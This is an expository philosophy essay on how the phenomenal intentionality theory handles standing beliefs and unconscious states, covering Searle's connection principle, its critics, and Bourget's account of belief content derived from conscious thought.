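# Standing beliefs and unconscious states in the phenomenal intentionality theory

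## Why states without experience are a problem for the theory

The phenomenal intentionality theory, a position in the philosophy of mind, uses conscious experience to explain how mental states can be about things. Philosophers who reject it usually explain this by causal or informational links between the brain and the world, or by the role an internal state plays among other internal states. In the survey *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel, who defends the theory, traces its name to two papers that circulated in the second half of the 1990s, one by Brian Loar and one by Terence Horgan and John Tienson.

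Suppose someone looks at a blue cup on a table. Her visual experience is about a blue cup in front of her. Philosophers call this *intentionality* (the term has no special connection to intending to do things), and they call what the state represents its *content*. Because the experience has a content, it can be accurate or inaccurate. It would be inaccurate if there were no cup there. There is also something it is like for her to see the cup. This felt side of the experience is *phenomenal consciousness*, and the particular way it feels, bluish and roundish and a little way off, is its *phenomenal character*. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) recount in *Consciousness and Intentionality* that for some decades philosophers widely assumed that intentionality and phenomenal consciousness were independent of each other.

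Defenders of the theory reject that assumption. They hold that an experience with exactly this character is already an experience of a blue cup and needs no causal history or outside interpreter to make it one. Kriegel accordingly defines *phenomenal intentionality* as the intentionality a state has purely in virtue of its phenomenal character. The theory also claims that all other intentionality derives at least partly from this kind. The usual model for derivation is language. The letters c-a-t stand for cats because people have thoughts about cats and use the letters to express them, but the thoughts do not get their content from the letters. Defenders apply the same model inside the mind. Experiences have content of their own, and a mental state without experience has whatever content it has because of experiences.

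Much of the theory's appeal comes from problems with rival theories. An experience of red tracks, at best, a disposition of surfaces to reflect light of around 650 nanometres. But Mendelovici and Bourget argue that the vivid quality people see when they see red is a different property. Other defenders argue that causal facts never settle whether someone is thinking of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts, but that the thought's phenomenal character does. They assume, controversially, that thinking has a phenomenal character of its own.

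### Strong, moderate and weak forms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), which its authors last revised in May 2026, separates three theses:

- Strong: all intentional states are phenomenal intentional states.
- Moderate: all intentional states either are phenomenal intentional states or have their intentionality at least partly in virtue of such states.
- Weak: some intentional states are phenomenal intentional states.

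The weak thesis is compatible with almost any view of unconscious belief. Many philosophers who want to explain consciousness in terms of representation, roughly the reverse of the present project, also accept it. The encyclopedia therefore treats it as a weakening of the theory rather than a version of it. The strong thesis is a special case of the moderate one, and relatively few people hold it. Most defenders stop at the moderate thesis, so "the theory" refers to that thesis unless otherwise specified.

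In the strong and moderate theses, "all" covers only actual states. A defender can allow that some merely possible states have content unconnected to experience, just as a defender of a causal theory can allow for possible content without the right causes. Particular versions may claim more, but describing an imaginary being that thinks without experiencing anything does not refute the theses as they stand. A critic needs an actual case, and standing beliefs are actual cases that everybody has in large numbers.

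This restriction applies only to the states that need explaining, not to the states that explain them. Mendelovici and Bourget define derived intentionality as intentionality that comes from other instances, "actual or merely possible", so an experience that nobody ever has could in principle supply the content of a belief that someone has now.

Kriegel also distinguishes several senses of "derives". On his own view, as on Colin McGinn's, all intentionality derives from phenomenal intentionality. John Searle requires only that the source be potentially phenomenal, meaning a state that could become conscious. Loar, Horgan and Horgan's co-authors require still less, only that the source stand in suitable inferential or causal relations to phenomenal intentionality. Kriegel therefore describes Searle's unconscious beliefs as having *underived* content, provided they could become conscious. The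 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels the same view differently, placing Searle among those who derive the content of such beliefs from conscious states.

### The sleeper who believes that monkeys like bananas

Now take a person in dreamless sleep who believes that monkeys like bananas. She picked this up years ago. She is not thinking about monkeys or about anything else, and she is having no experience at all. If someone woke her and asked, she would say yes, of course they do. Three claims about her case and others like it each look plausible:

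1. All content is experiential content, that is, content a state has through its own phenomenal character.
2. Standing beliefs, such as the sleeper's, are not experienced.
3. Standing beliefs have content.

They cannot all be true. If the sleeper's belief has content and she is not experiencing it, then some content is not experiential.

The claim that standing beliefs are not experienced is the hardest of these to dispute. Mendelovici and Bourget observe that there is nothing it is like to believe that monkeys like bananas, at least while one is not entertaining the thought. Dreamless sleep shows this more clearly than ordinary inattention does, because the sleeper has no experience that background beliefs could faintly affect, as someone might suggest they do when a person is awake.

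The main reason to think that standing beliefs have content is the way people talk about belief. People say that the sleeper believes something true about monkeys. She also seems to agree with a zookeeper who is awake and thinking the same thing at that moment, which is hard to explain unless her belief and his thought have the same content. Mendelovici and Bourget call it reasonable to assume that states without experience can have the same contents as conscious ones, although they reject the picture of standing belief that usually goes with this assumption.

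Defenders of the strong thesis hold that all content is experiential, so they must give up one of the other two claims. Defenders of the moderate thesis can hold the weaker claim that all content is either experiential or derived from experiential content. This is consistent with everything said about the sleeper, but it does not yet explain how the belief of a person who is experiencing nothing gets its content from experience. Defenders of the moderate thesis still need to say whose experience the content is derived from, and how.

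Vitasovic (2016), in *Unconscious Content*, states the conflict with two claims instead of three: intentional contents reduce to phenomenal character, and there are genuinely intentional unconscious states. These contradict each other only if unconscious states have no phenomenal character. Vitasovic drops that assumption and argues for unconscious phenomenal character. She also thinks that anyone who derives the content of unconscious states from conscious ones has abandoned the programme. This charge depends heavily on the word "genuinely". On her definition, a genuinely intentional state gets its intentionality neither from another state nor from anything else outside itself, which rules out derived content. The charge is fair against defenders of the strong thesis, but the moderate thesis allowed for derived content from the start, and its defenders have no obvious reason to accept her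 definition. Her objection still raises the good question of whether merely derived content is enough to make the sleeper's belief a belief about monkeys.

### Standing, unconscious occurrent and subpersonal states

The sleeper's belief is a *standing* state, one that a person counts as having whatever she is now thinking or experiencing. An *occurrent* state is one that is happening now, such as a judgement or a perception. Most of the obvious examples of occurrent states are conscious, but some philosophers hold that a person can also have occurrent thoughts of which she is unaware. Coleman (2022), in *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief*, argues for such thoughts along Freudian lines. For instance, a man's resentment of his brother might be shaping what he says at dinner without his being aware of it.

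The man's resentment, if it exists, is a state of the man himself, whereas *subpersonal* states belong to a part of the cognitive system, and nobody ascribes them to the person as thoughts or beliefs. Cognitive scientists posit them in early vision and in the processing of syntax. For example, a stage of the visual system may represent an edge at a certain angle without the person believing anything about that edge.

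The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses such representations under the heading of unconscious occurrent states, which fits most of them. But whether a state is occurring now is a separate question from whether it belongs to the person or to some part of her. Tacit knowledge of grammar, which Mendelovici and Bourget also list among the awkward cases, seems to be subpersonal, yet a speaker presumably keeps it while she sleeps, just as she keeps her beliefs.

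Because of these differences, an account that works for the sleeper's belief may not apply to an early visual representation of an edge. The sleeper can wake up and consciously think that monkeys like bananas, so a theorist can appeal to a possible experience with the right content. But no one consciously thinks the contents that psychologists assign to early visual processing, at least not in that form.

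The terms "standing" and "dispositional" can also mislead, because many writers use them as synonyms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does so in its article on belief, yet the same article describes a picture on which beliefs are mental representations whose contents remain stored when they are not active. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates that picture with Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and may thereby acquire a representation of the fact, which he can later recall. The stored representation helps to explain why Kai has certain dispositions, such as the disposition to answer correctly when someone asks about snails, but it is not itself a disposition. Other philosophers think that believing something consists in having such dispositions and does not require a stored representation.

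So "standing" is best kept as a neutral word for beliefs like the sleeper's, leaving open what those beliefs are. Bartlett (2018) supports this separation in *Occurrent states*. He proposes that occurrent states are active states, and rejects both the common equation of non-occurrent states with dispositional ones and the equation of occurrent states with conscious ones. If "occurrent" meant "conscious", Coleman's unconscious occurrent thoughts would be impossible by definition.

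The choice matters particularly for the phenomenal intentionality theory. If the sleeper's belief is just a disposition to think, consciously, that monkeys like bananas, then it is already connected with experience, and the main remaining question is whether a disposition to have a contentful thought is itself a contentful state. If her belief is instead a stored item, it exists all night, and something has to make it about monkeys while she sleeps.

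### Eliminativism, inflationism and derivativism

Defenders of the theory can respond in three ways to a state that seems to have content but no experience. An *eliminativist* denies either that the state exists or that it is intentional. On the first view, the sleeper has no belief about monkeys while she sleeps. On the second, she has something, perhaps a disposition to think certain thoughts, but it does not represent anything. Both views give up the claim that standing beliefs have content.

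An *inflationist* holds that the state has phenomenal character after all and gets its content from it. This is hard to defend for standing beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no known defenders. For subpersonal states the idea is less strange than it sounds. Mendelovici and Bourget point out that one's neighbour has experiences of which one is not aware, so perhaps one's own brain does too. They find this plausible for some cases, such as blindsight (in which people respond to things they report not seeing), but doubt that it could cover all the representations that cognitive scientists posit, because there are too many kinds with too many inaccessible contents.

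A *derivativist* accepts that the state has content but no experience, and holds that its content comes at least partly from states that do have experience. Only someone who holds the moderate thesis without the strong one can give this reply. It preserves the ordinary view of the sleeper, but the derivativist must explain how the derivation works.

The table below lists the positions that the encyclopedia's 2026 revision attributes to the main authors. A dash means the revision gives no clear position.

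| Author | Standing states | Subpersonal states |
|---|---|---|
| John Searle | Derivativism | Eliminativism, unless the state could become conscious |
| David Bourget | Derivativism | Inflationism for some, derivativism for others |
| Uriah Kriegel | Derivativism | Derivativism |
| Adam Pautz | Derivativism | — |
| Terence Horgan, John Tienson, George Graham | Content granted, but outside the scope of their 2002 theory | Derivativism (2002, 2012); eliminativism (2007) |
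| Galen Strawson | Eliminativism | — |
| David Pitt | Eliminativism | Inflationism for some |
| Angela Mendelovici | Eliminativism | Mostly eliminativism; some may have hidden experience |
| Sam Coleman | — | Inflationism for some |

The row for Horgan and his colleagues needs to be read with caution. The years refer to different papers by different combinations of authors, and the encyclopedia places these philosophers on one side in its overview of the theory and on the other in its discussion of cognitive science. Elsewhere it says they would give standing beliefs content through functional relations to conscious states, which fits poorly with leaving such beliefs out of the theory's scope.

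The disagreement about the sleeper between eliminativists and derivativists may be smaller than it looks in the table. Most of them agree that her belief involves a disposition to have conscious thoughts about monkeys and bananas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remaining disagreement might be partly terminological. Mendelovici and Bourget fix the meaning of "intentionality" by pointing to conscious thoughts and visual experiences, and they leave standing beliefs out of these examples because introspection does not reveal them in the same way. They concede that if they included standing beliefs, their eliminativism would probably count as derivativism. But changing the definition would still leave open whether the sleeper has a stored representation or only a disposition, and whether a disposition to think something can have that thought's content before the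 thought occurs.

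## Searle's account of unconscious states as potentially conscious

A sleeper's brain is in many states she is unaware of, and most of them are not beliefs. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares his belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, when he is not thinking about it, with the fatty sheathing around his nerve fibres. Neither is conscious, and he assumes that his mental life also depends on the sheathing, but only the belief is mental. He explains the difference by arguing that the belief is the sort of thing that could be conscious. He generalises this into the *connection principle*, according to which all unconscious intentional states are in principle accessible to consciousness.

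His argument for the principle relies on *aspectual shape*. People always represent an object in some particular way, or under some aspect. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both Venus, but a man can believe he is looking at the Morning Star without believing he is looking at the Evening Star. Someone can also want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. For Searle, the aspect under which a state represents its object is part of what makes it the state it is, so these are different beliefs and different desires. He adds that the aspect must matter to the agent. From her own point of view, she wants water and not H2O.

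### The argument for the connection principle

Searle published a long version of the argument in 1989 and a condensed one in 1990. The version in the book has seven steps:

1. Some things have intentionality of their own, and others only behave as if they had it. Only the first kind is mental.
2. Unconscious intentional states have intentionality of their own.
3. All states with intentionality of their own, conscious or not, have aspectual shape.
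4. No description of behaviour or of the nervous system fully captures aspectual shape.
5. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists entirely of processes in the nervous system.
6. So an unconscious intentional state can only be a possible conscious thought or experience.
7. So it consists in features of the brain that are capable of causing conscious thoughts.

The distinction in the first step keeps us from having to count everything as mental. We can say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom by the easiest route, but if that made water mental, everything would be. By contrast, Searle insists that talk about a sleeping person's beliefs is literally true, and that it would explain nothing if it were a metaphor.

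For the fourth step, Searle points out that whatever a person does to get water, she also does to get H2O. Asking her which she wants does not help, because her answer shows this only if she means by "water" and "H2O" what the questioner means. He thinks the same holds for the brain. Even if a perfect brain scanner could show that someone wanted water and not H2O, the scientist would be inferring this from a law linking patterns of neural firing with desires. The description of the firing would not mention an aspect.

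The sleeper's belief about monkeys seems to raise a problem. It has an aspectual shape, but while she sleeps it consists only of neurons, and neurons as such have no aspectual shape. Searle thinks the only solution is that her neurons could cause a conscious thought with that shape.

Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, fills in the missing steps of this last move and shows that it needs an extra assumption. If the sleeper's neurons are not enough to give her belief its aspectual shape, the belief must get it from a relation to something else, and Searle assumes that only a conscious thought could play this role. There may be an alternative that nobody has thought of yet. Ludwig quotes Searle's own description of the argument as "explanatory though not demonstrative".

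Ludwig accepts the connection principle but thinks Searle's argument for it fails for a more serious reason. Searle holds that brain processes are causally sufficient for all mental facts. So when the zookeeper consciously thinks that monkeys like bananas, his neurons give his thought its aspectual shape, even though no description of the neurons entails that it has that shape. Searle then has to explain why the sleeper's neurons can't do the same for her belief. He might mean only that a description of her neurons does not entail an aspectual shape, but that is equally true of the zookeeper, so it gives no reason to look beyond her neurons. He might mean that neurons never produce aspectual shape, but that contradicts his own view of the zookeeper. Or he might mean that neurons fail to produce it only when the state is unconscious, which his opponents deny. Ludwig's criticism seems right.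 It does not refute the principle, but it leaves it without much support. Ludwig would look for a better argument in the question of what makes an unconscious state one person's and not another's.

### Introspective access and the disposition to think

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two meanings of "accessible to consciousness" in Searle's book. It can mean that the sleeper, once awake, could become aware of her belief by introspection, with a conscious thought about her own mind such as "I believe that monkeys like bananas". It can also mean that her belief is a disposition to produce the conscious thought "monkeys like bananas", which is about monkeys.

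Searle's argument requires the dispositional reading of "potentially conscious", because introspection could at most reveal an aspectual shape that the belief already had, and Searle is trying to explain how the belief can have one. He also says that introspection has nothing to do with the essential features of consciousness. The introspective reading fits naturally with a picture he considers naive, on which unconscious beliefs are like fish that keep their shape when they swim too deep for anyone to see.

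On Searle's account, a sleeper who believes that monkeys like bananas has a neural structure that could cause her to think so consciously. Searle compares ascribing this belief to her with calling a liquid bleach or poison, which ascribes to its chemistry a power to produce certain effects. *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality* (González-Castán, 1999) quotes him as saying that a sleeping man's brain contains only neural structures that enable him to think and act when he gets around to it. Searle does not think that a sentence about monkeys is stored in the sleeper's head.

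Something may also block the structure's power to cause conscious thoughts. If an injury left the structure intact but kept the sleeper from ever thinking about monkeys again, she would still have the belief. Searle treats repression in the same way. He also considers people who have the brain configuration that accompanies wanting water in everyone else, but who are built so that they can never become conscious of wanting it. He replies that their brain state is still of a kind that causes the conscious desire, but something blocks it. He does rule out intentional states that are inaccessible even in principle, and so he rejects many of the representations that cognitive scientists posit.

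### Fodor and Lepore on "potentially conscious"

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), doubt that any version of the principle is both plausible and in conflict with something cognitive scientists believe. In a passage that Kriegel quotes, Searle claims both that no being could have intentional states unless it could have conscious ones, and that every unconscious intentional state is itself potentially conscious. Fodor and Lepore find the first claim plausible but see no conflict with cognitive science, because the unconscious states that cognitive scientists posit all belong, as far as anyone knows, to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. Any conflict would therefore have to come from the second claim.

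If Searle's principle means only that we can conceive of the state's being conscious, nobody disagrees. Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that makes people aware of all the mental processes they use in learning and speaking English. Such a pill would not obviously refute linguists' theories. It is also not enough that some state with the same content could be conscious. Suppose that English speakers unconsciously follow a certain rule of grammar. A linguist who writes about the rule has conscious thoughts with the same content, so this version of the principle is true even of the states Searle wants to exclude. Fodor and Lepore conclude that he needs to say that the particular unconscious state in a particular speaker could itself have been conscious.

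Fodor and Lepore then argue that this is implausible. Whether a state is a belief, a doubt or a wish depends at least partly on what it causes, and becoming conscious changes what a state causes. Becoming conscious could therefore change what kind of state it is, and then the conscious state would not be the original one. Their example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when people guess the first letter and the number of syllables much better than chance. One standard explanation is that a mental representation of the word is active, but not active enough to be conscious. Once it is active enough, its effects are very different. Perhaps, then, no event of having a word on the tip of one's tongue could have been an event of consciously remembering it. Fodor and Lepore do not claim to know this, but they say that the principle, as formulated, requires that nothing of the kind ever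 happens, and that there is no reason to believe that. They admit that the objection is technical.

Searle replied in the same year, and González-Castán quotes the main passages. Searle saw no mystery in "potentially". A substance is a poison even when it is poisoning nobody, as long as its causal structure enables it to. He also thought that the skull contains only a brain that is sometimes conscious and sometimes not, and that the grammar of "conscious mental states" and "unconscious mental states" misleads people into looking for two types of object. On his account, statements about unconscious mental states describe the brain's causal powers.

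This is a good answer to the worry about identity. A neural structure need not be the same state as the thought it causes, just as a poison is not the same thing as the death it causes. The sleeper's belief would outlast any thought about monkeys she had on waking. The answer also lets the principle exclude some states, since the linguist's conscious thoughts about a rule presumably come from his research and not from the structure he uses to apply the rule when he talks.

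But the pill is still a problem. If such a pill is possible, one could say that the structures behind everyone's grammar have always been able to cause conscious thoughts and that the pill removes an obstacle. Searle says the same about the people who cannot become conscious of wanting water. He would have to explain why the pill gives the brain a new power instead of unblocking an old one, and the comparison with poison does not help him do so. González-Castán adds that a conscious thought results from a series of changes in the brain, and that Searle gives no way to tell which stage is the unconscious belief.

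### Whether aspectual shape already involves consciousness

Van Gulick (1995), in *Why the connection argument doesn't work*, attacks Searle's notion of aspectual shape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that Searle tacitly builds consciousness into the notion, and that on a less contentious understanding of aspectual shape, Searle has not shown that only consciousness can account for it.

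Suppose someone has one internal representation of Venus that makes her look west after sunset and another that makes her look east before sunrise, and nothing in her connects the two. In one legitimate sense, which does not mention experience, she represents Venus in two ways. In a richer sense, she represents Venus as Hesperus only if Venus figures that way in her own point of view. Searle's introductory example of aspectual shape, the conscious experience of seeing a car, suggests the richer sense, as does his requirement that the aspect matter to the agent. But it is far from obvious that a belief has aspectual shape in this sense while the believer is in dreamless sleep. According to a related diagnosis in *Consciousness and the first person* (2007), Searle's premise that only conscious states have aspects intrinsically rests on a Cartesian assumption that there is no subjectivity without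 consciousness.

Searle's discussion of zombies, beings with no consciousness at all, suggests how he would answer. Suppose engineers build a zombie that looks for water and program it to announce that it wants water but not H2O. Searle asks what would make it true that the zombie means by "water" what people mean by it. He borrows an argument from W. V. Quine, who held that all the facts about a speaker's verbal behaviour leave open whether a word means "rabbit" or "stage in the life history of a rabbit". Searle concludes that there is no fact about which of such rival meanings the zombie's words have, so its states have no aspectual shape and no intentionality. On this view the two unconnected representations of Venus would not amount to aspects. But Quine's argument is about behaviour, and a critic can say that the zombie's internal organisation settles what its behaviour leaves open.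 To rule that out, Searle has to rely on his claim that no facts about the nervous system constitute an aspect, which is much less compelling without the assumption that aspects are aspects of experience.

### Present content from a possible effect

Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, accuses Searle of contradicting himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Pitt claims that Searle accepts that a state must be phenomenal to be intentional, and objects that Searle's unconscious states are not phenomenal. Taken literally, the charge is doubtful, since the connection principle requires only that an intentional state be conscious or potentially conscious. But it points to a real weakness in Searle's account. A person who could be in pain is not, for that reason, in pain. Similarly, if consciousness matters because it alone supplies aspectual shape, it is unclear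 why the ability to cause a conscious state should be enough.

On Searle's account, the sleeper's belief has an aspectual shape now, but the belief now consists only of neurons, and he says that there is no aspectual shape at their level. She does have the capacity now to produce a thought with that shape, just as a poisonous liquid has the capacity now to poison. But things do not in general have the features of what they can cause. González-Castán objects that if the capacity to produce a conscious thought makes a brain state an unconscious thought, a seed ought to be an unconscious tree. Schröder, in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, likewise denies that potential consciousness preserves aspectual shape as actual consciousness does.

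González-Castán also compares two kinds of adjective. A red T-shirt is a T-shirt, but a false diamond is not a diamond. Searle wants "unconscious" to work like "red", so that an unconscious belief is a belief with content, but his description of what is in the sleeper's head makes it work more like "false".

Searle's best option is probably to say that, for an unconscious belief, having an aspectual shape is just being able to cause a thought with that shape. He comes close to this when he discusses a patient whose chronic back pain sometimes wakes him. We can say that the pain continued unfelt while the patient slept, or that it stopped and the underlying process started it again. Searle thinks these descriptions differ only in vocabulary, since the facts are the same, and that the old dispute over whether unconscious mental states exist was also only about words. This makes his account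 consistent, but it is then hard to see what is left of his claim that the sleeper's belief has intentionality of its own, in the same literal sense as the zookeeper's thought.

That claim matters when unconscious beliefs explain action. Fodor and Lepore mention a man who puts sugar in his coffee to sweeten it, without consciously thinking that the sugar will do so. They consider Searle wise to grant such states original content, because otherwise the belief could not literally be an intentional cause of the man's action. But if its content consists in a capacity to produce a conscious thought, and no such thought occurs, the content seems to play no part in moving his hand. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that Searle cannot both deny aspectual shape to objective phenomena and allow unconscious mental causation.

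*Do Unconscious Mental States Exist?*, a dissertation on Freud and Searle, proposes a repair that adds biological function: a nonconscious brain state has content if its natural function is to represent what some specific conscious content represents. The conscious content determines what the state represents, and the function, which the state keeps during sleep, makes that content genuine. But the dissertation explains natural functions as naturally selected effects, and the sleeper learned about monkeys and bananas only a few years ago. Evolution did not select the resulting structure in her brain, so its function would have to come from the general capacity for learning that produced it.

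## Bourget's derivation of standing beliefs from the subject's own conscious states

Searle wanted the sleeper's belief to have intentionality of its own, but had trouble explaining how a capacity to cause conscious thoughts could provide it. Bourget (2010), in *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, keeps something like this capacity but drops the claim that the belief has intentionality of its own. On his account, the sleeper's belief has content only because it is connected to other states that have content, in particular the thoughts she is disposed to have when awake.

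The paper is mainly about consciousness. Bourget assumes that experiences are intentional states of a special kind, a view called *representationalism*, and asks what makes them special. Michael Tye had answered, in part, that experiences are in a position to influence beliefs and desires. Bourget answers that experiences are the intentional states that do not depend on other intentional states. It follows that every belief that is not an experience depends on some other intentional state.

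### The definition of "derived"

According to Bourget, a state is *derived* if other intentional states, or relations to other intentional states, must at least partly realise it. To realise a state, in his usage, is to be that in virtue of which it obtains. Written sentences are derived in this sense. Two theses then make experiences exactly the underived states:

- The originality thesis: all possible phenomenal states are underived intentional states.
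- The derivation thesis: all possible non-phenomenal intentional states are derived.

Someone looking at a white computer screen usually has many beliefs about screens. Because of the word "must" in the definition, her experience of white is not a derived state as long as an experience of that kind could occur without those beliefs. Unlike the moderate thesis, both theses also apply to creatures that have never existed, because they include the word "possible".

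### Deference, composition, disposition and matching

Bourget describes four ways a mental state could be derived. He does not claim that these are the only ones, and he allows that one state may be derived in several ways at once.

The first is deference to other speakers. A child learning to talk says, sincerely, that the barrister wasn't nice to daddy. She barely knows what a barrister is, but it is natural to describe her as believing that a barrister was not nice to her father. Her belief seems to get this content from the conventions of her language, and so ultimately from the minds of other people.

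Composition is simpler. Someone might experience redness while believing that it will rain, and we could treat the combination as a single state. This combined state is partly about rain, and it is derived from the experience and the belief because it cannot exist without them.

Bourget illustrates derivation through dispositions with the belief about monkeys and bananas, which he has while asleep. We would not say that he believed this unless he were disposed to think it, with a certain conviction, when suitably prompted in the right conditions. He therefore seems to count as having the belief at least partly because he is disposed to have that thought.

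The last mechanism, matching, relies on a distinction that David Chalmers, Frank Jackson and others draw between two contents of a sentence such as "Water is H2O". The sentence's *narrow* content depends only on the state of the speaker's brain. This content might be that the actual watery stuff is the stuff scientists call "H2O", which explains why the sentence was news to people. The *wide* content also depends on the speaker's surroundings. It is the trivial proposition that H2O is H2O, which explains why the sentence could not have been false. The word "water" has H2O as its wide content because H2O is what actually fits the description "watery stuff". Bourget suggests that thoughts may work the same way, so that a thought about H2O gets that content partly from a thought about watery stuff.

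Here Bourget shows only what derived mental states could look like. He argues separately that all non-phenomenal intentional states are in fact derived.

### Void and minimal functionalism

The argument has two premises:

1. Every possible underived intentional state is either an attitude or a phenomenal state.
2. Every possible attitude is derived.

So every possible underived intentional state is a phenomenal state. By "attitudes" Bourget means states such as believing, wanting, fearing and wondering.

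To support the first premise, Bourget asks the reader to imagine Void, a being that has mental states but by its nature cannot have attitudes or experiences, so it believes, wants and feels nothing. He finds that he cannot imagine such a being. He adds that even when people talk loosely about the minds of simple things, they attribute attitudes or experiences to them, as when they say that an immune system learns or that a flower senses something. If we could not describe a flower this way even metaphorically, we would not be tempted to attribute mental states to it.

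This evidence is modest, because someone impressed by cognitive science could describe a creature with nothing in it but edge detectors and similar mechanisms, and insist that the states of these mechanisms have content. Bourget admits that his argument may not cover such states. He discusses them separately and suggests, among other things, that they count as intentional only within a larger system. But the sleeper's belief is clearly an attitude, so the second premise is enough to show that it is derived, whatever we think about Void.

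To support the second premise, Bourget compares attitudes with experiences. A stick half in water looks bent, but someone looking at it need not believe or want it to be bent. An image of a beach can pop into a person's mind without her having any attitude towards a beach. Bourget argues that adding dispositions to behave in certain ways would not be enough to turn these experiences into beliefs or desires, because the same behaviour is compatible with different sets of beliefs and desires. A man who walks towards a shop that sells umbrellas may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe that it won't and want a present for his sister. Bourget concludes that other mental states, or dispositions to have them, must be added. Perhaps believing that the stick is bent requires a disposition to feel a certain conviction, or to form other attitudes that fit with the belief.

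Bourget calls the resulting view *minimal functionalism*. It holds that a state is an attitude partly because of its relations to other intentional states. Full functionalism makes the stronger claim that the right relations are enough to make something a belief, and its critics describe systems that have the right organisation but apparently no understanding. Such cases do not threaten minimal functionalism, because it does not claim that the relations are enough. Bourget finds a version of minimal functionalism even in Galen Strawson, who is unsympathetic to functionalism but links desire to being pleased if the desired thing comes about.

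One objection is that functionalists can define belief without mental vocabulary, as a state that stands in a certain pattern of causal relations to other states. Bourget replies that these other states are intentional however we describe them. Otherwise, functionalism would imply that the intentionality of written sentences is underived too.

Another objection is that some attitudes seem to be experiences. A strong urge to eat a piece of cake, for example, is felt and also seems to be a desire. Bourget imagines feeling such an urge while showing signs of loathing the cake, offering it to his neighbour and being relieved when she accepts. He would say that he felt as if he wanted the cake but did not really want it. Readers who disagree can restrict the second premise to attitudes that are not experiences, and the conclusion still follows. The restriction also does not change the case of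 the sleeper. Supposing that her belief is inaccessible to introspection does not help either, because Bourget thinks that the unconscious attitudes Freud described are, if anything, more closely tied to dispositions to have other mental states than ordinary beliefs are.

Minimal functionalism is plausible, but it establishes less about content than the word "derived" suggests. It concerns what makes a state a belief rather than a wish, and does not explain what makes the state about monkeys. Bourget himself counts Jerry Fodor among the functionalists about attitudes, and Fodor explains content by causal links between symbols in the brain and things in the world. A follower of Fodor could say that the sleeper has a stored symbol that is about monkeys because monkeys cause it, and that the sentence containing it counts as something she believes because of how it interacts with her other states.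 Her belief would then be derived by Bourget's definition, since it could not be a belief without relations to other intentional states. But its being about monkeys would not depend on those states or on experience.

The general argument is therefore not enough to defend the phenomenal intentionality theory. Bourget also needs the more specific claim that the sleeper's belief has its content because of the content of the thoughts she is disposed to have.

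### What it takes to reach experience

The derivation thesis implies that the sleeper's belief depends on some other intentional state, but that state could be another belief, which depends on a further belief, and so on. Bourget therefore distinguishes his thesis from the *strong derivation thesis*, that all possible non-phenomenal intentional states derive from phenomenal states. He reads Searle, McGinn, Kriegel and others as sympathetic to the strong thesis, and finds something like it in the British empiricists, Brentano and Russell.

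Unlike the strong thesis, the weaker thesis allows for a creature with beliefs but no experiences, as long as each of its beliefs depends partly on others.

To get from one thesis to the other, Bourget also assumes that derivation cannot go on forever or run in a circle. Every chain of derivation must then end in a state that is not itself derived. The derivation thesis implies that any such state is an experience, so every belief derives at least partly from experience.

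Bourget describes the added assumption only as tempting, and it is less secure than it looks because he is willing to accept *holism* about attitudes, the view that they necessarily come in large packages. On a holistic view, the belief that monkeys like bananas might depend on beliefs about animals and food, which depend in turn on one another and on the belief about monkeys. Some philosophers would say that this circular, or nearly circular, dependence is harmless, since the whole package could come into existence together. Bourget can respond that beliefs whose contents depended only on one another would have no definite content, just as a dictionary is no help to someone who doesn't already understand some of the words. This response is reasonable, but it is an additional argument about content that minimal functionalism does not supply.

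### From the sleeper's belief to experience

The dispositional account of standing belief avoids the circle because it connects the sleeper's belief directly to an occurrent thought. In 2010 Bourget claimed only that such beliefs consist at least partly in dispositions to have occurrent thoughts. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) goes further and suggests that believing something non-occurrently is arguably just being disposed to think it whenever one rationally ought to. For instance, the sleeper, once awake, would think that monkeys like bananas when this bore on what she was already thinking about, such as what to pack for a visit to a monkey sanctuary.

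The thought must also come with conviction. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, points out that he may be disposed to daydream about leaving his office on the back of a dragon without believing that he will. He therefore reads Bourget as treating beliefs as dispositions to *judge*. Overgaard and Salice independently defend part of this idea in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, where they argue that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to access its content in a corresponding conscious judgement. Others deny this, and both Schiller and Christopher Peacocke offer cases in which a person's conduct seems to reveal a belief that does not fit her judgements.

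For Bourget, the paradigm beliefs are the ones people have while thinking about something else. Judgements are so different from these that he would rather not call them beliefs at all. On his view, the sleeper has a belief about monkeys. The zookeeper presumably has it too, but his conscious thought that monkeys like bananas is not itself a belief.

Defenders who think that conscious thoughts have a rich phenomenal character could end the chain at the thought. The sleeper's belief would get its content from the thought, which would have that content through its own phenomenal character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bourget thinks that the phenomenal character of many thoughts is too thin for this. Those thoughts would then need to get their content from somewhere else.

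Bourget's best example is a belief about the volume of the Sun, which is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. He can use this figure in calculations and draw conclusions from it, such as that he could not eat the Sun. But he says that the same things would be running through his mind if the numeral stood for a number ten times larger. His experience while thinking the thought therefore does not determine which number the thought is about.

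More recently, Bourget has called such thoughts "empty", as opposed to "graspy" thoughts, which can have the same content, in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*. Tara, who is twelve, reads that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She believes it and reasons about it well, but she doesn't properly appreciate how big the Sun is until she sees a scale drawing. Bourget argues that to grasp a content is, with some qualifications, to have it in consciousness. So before she saw the drawing, Tara could think the thought without experiencing its full content.

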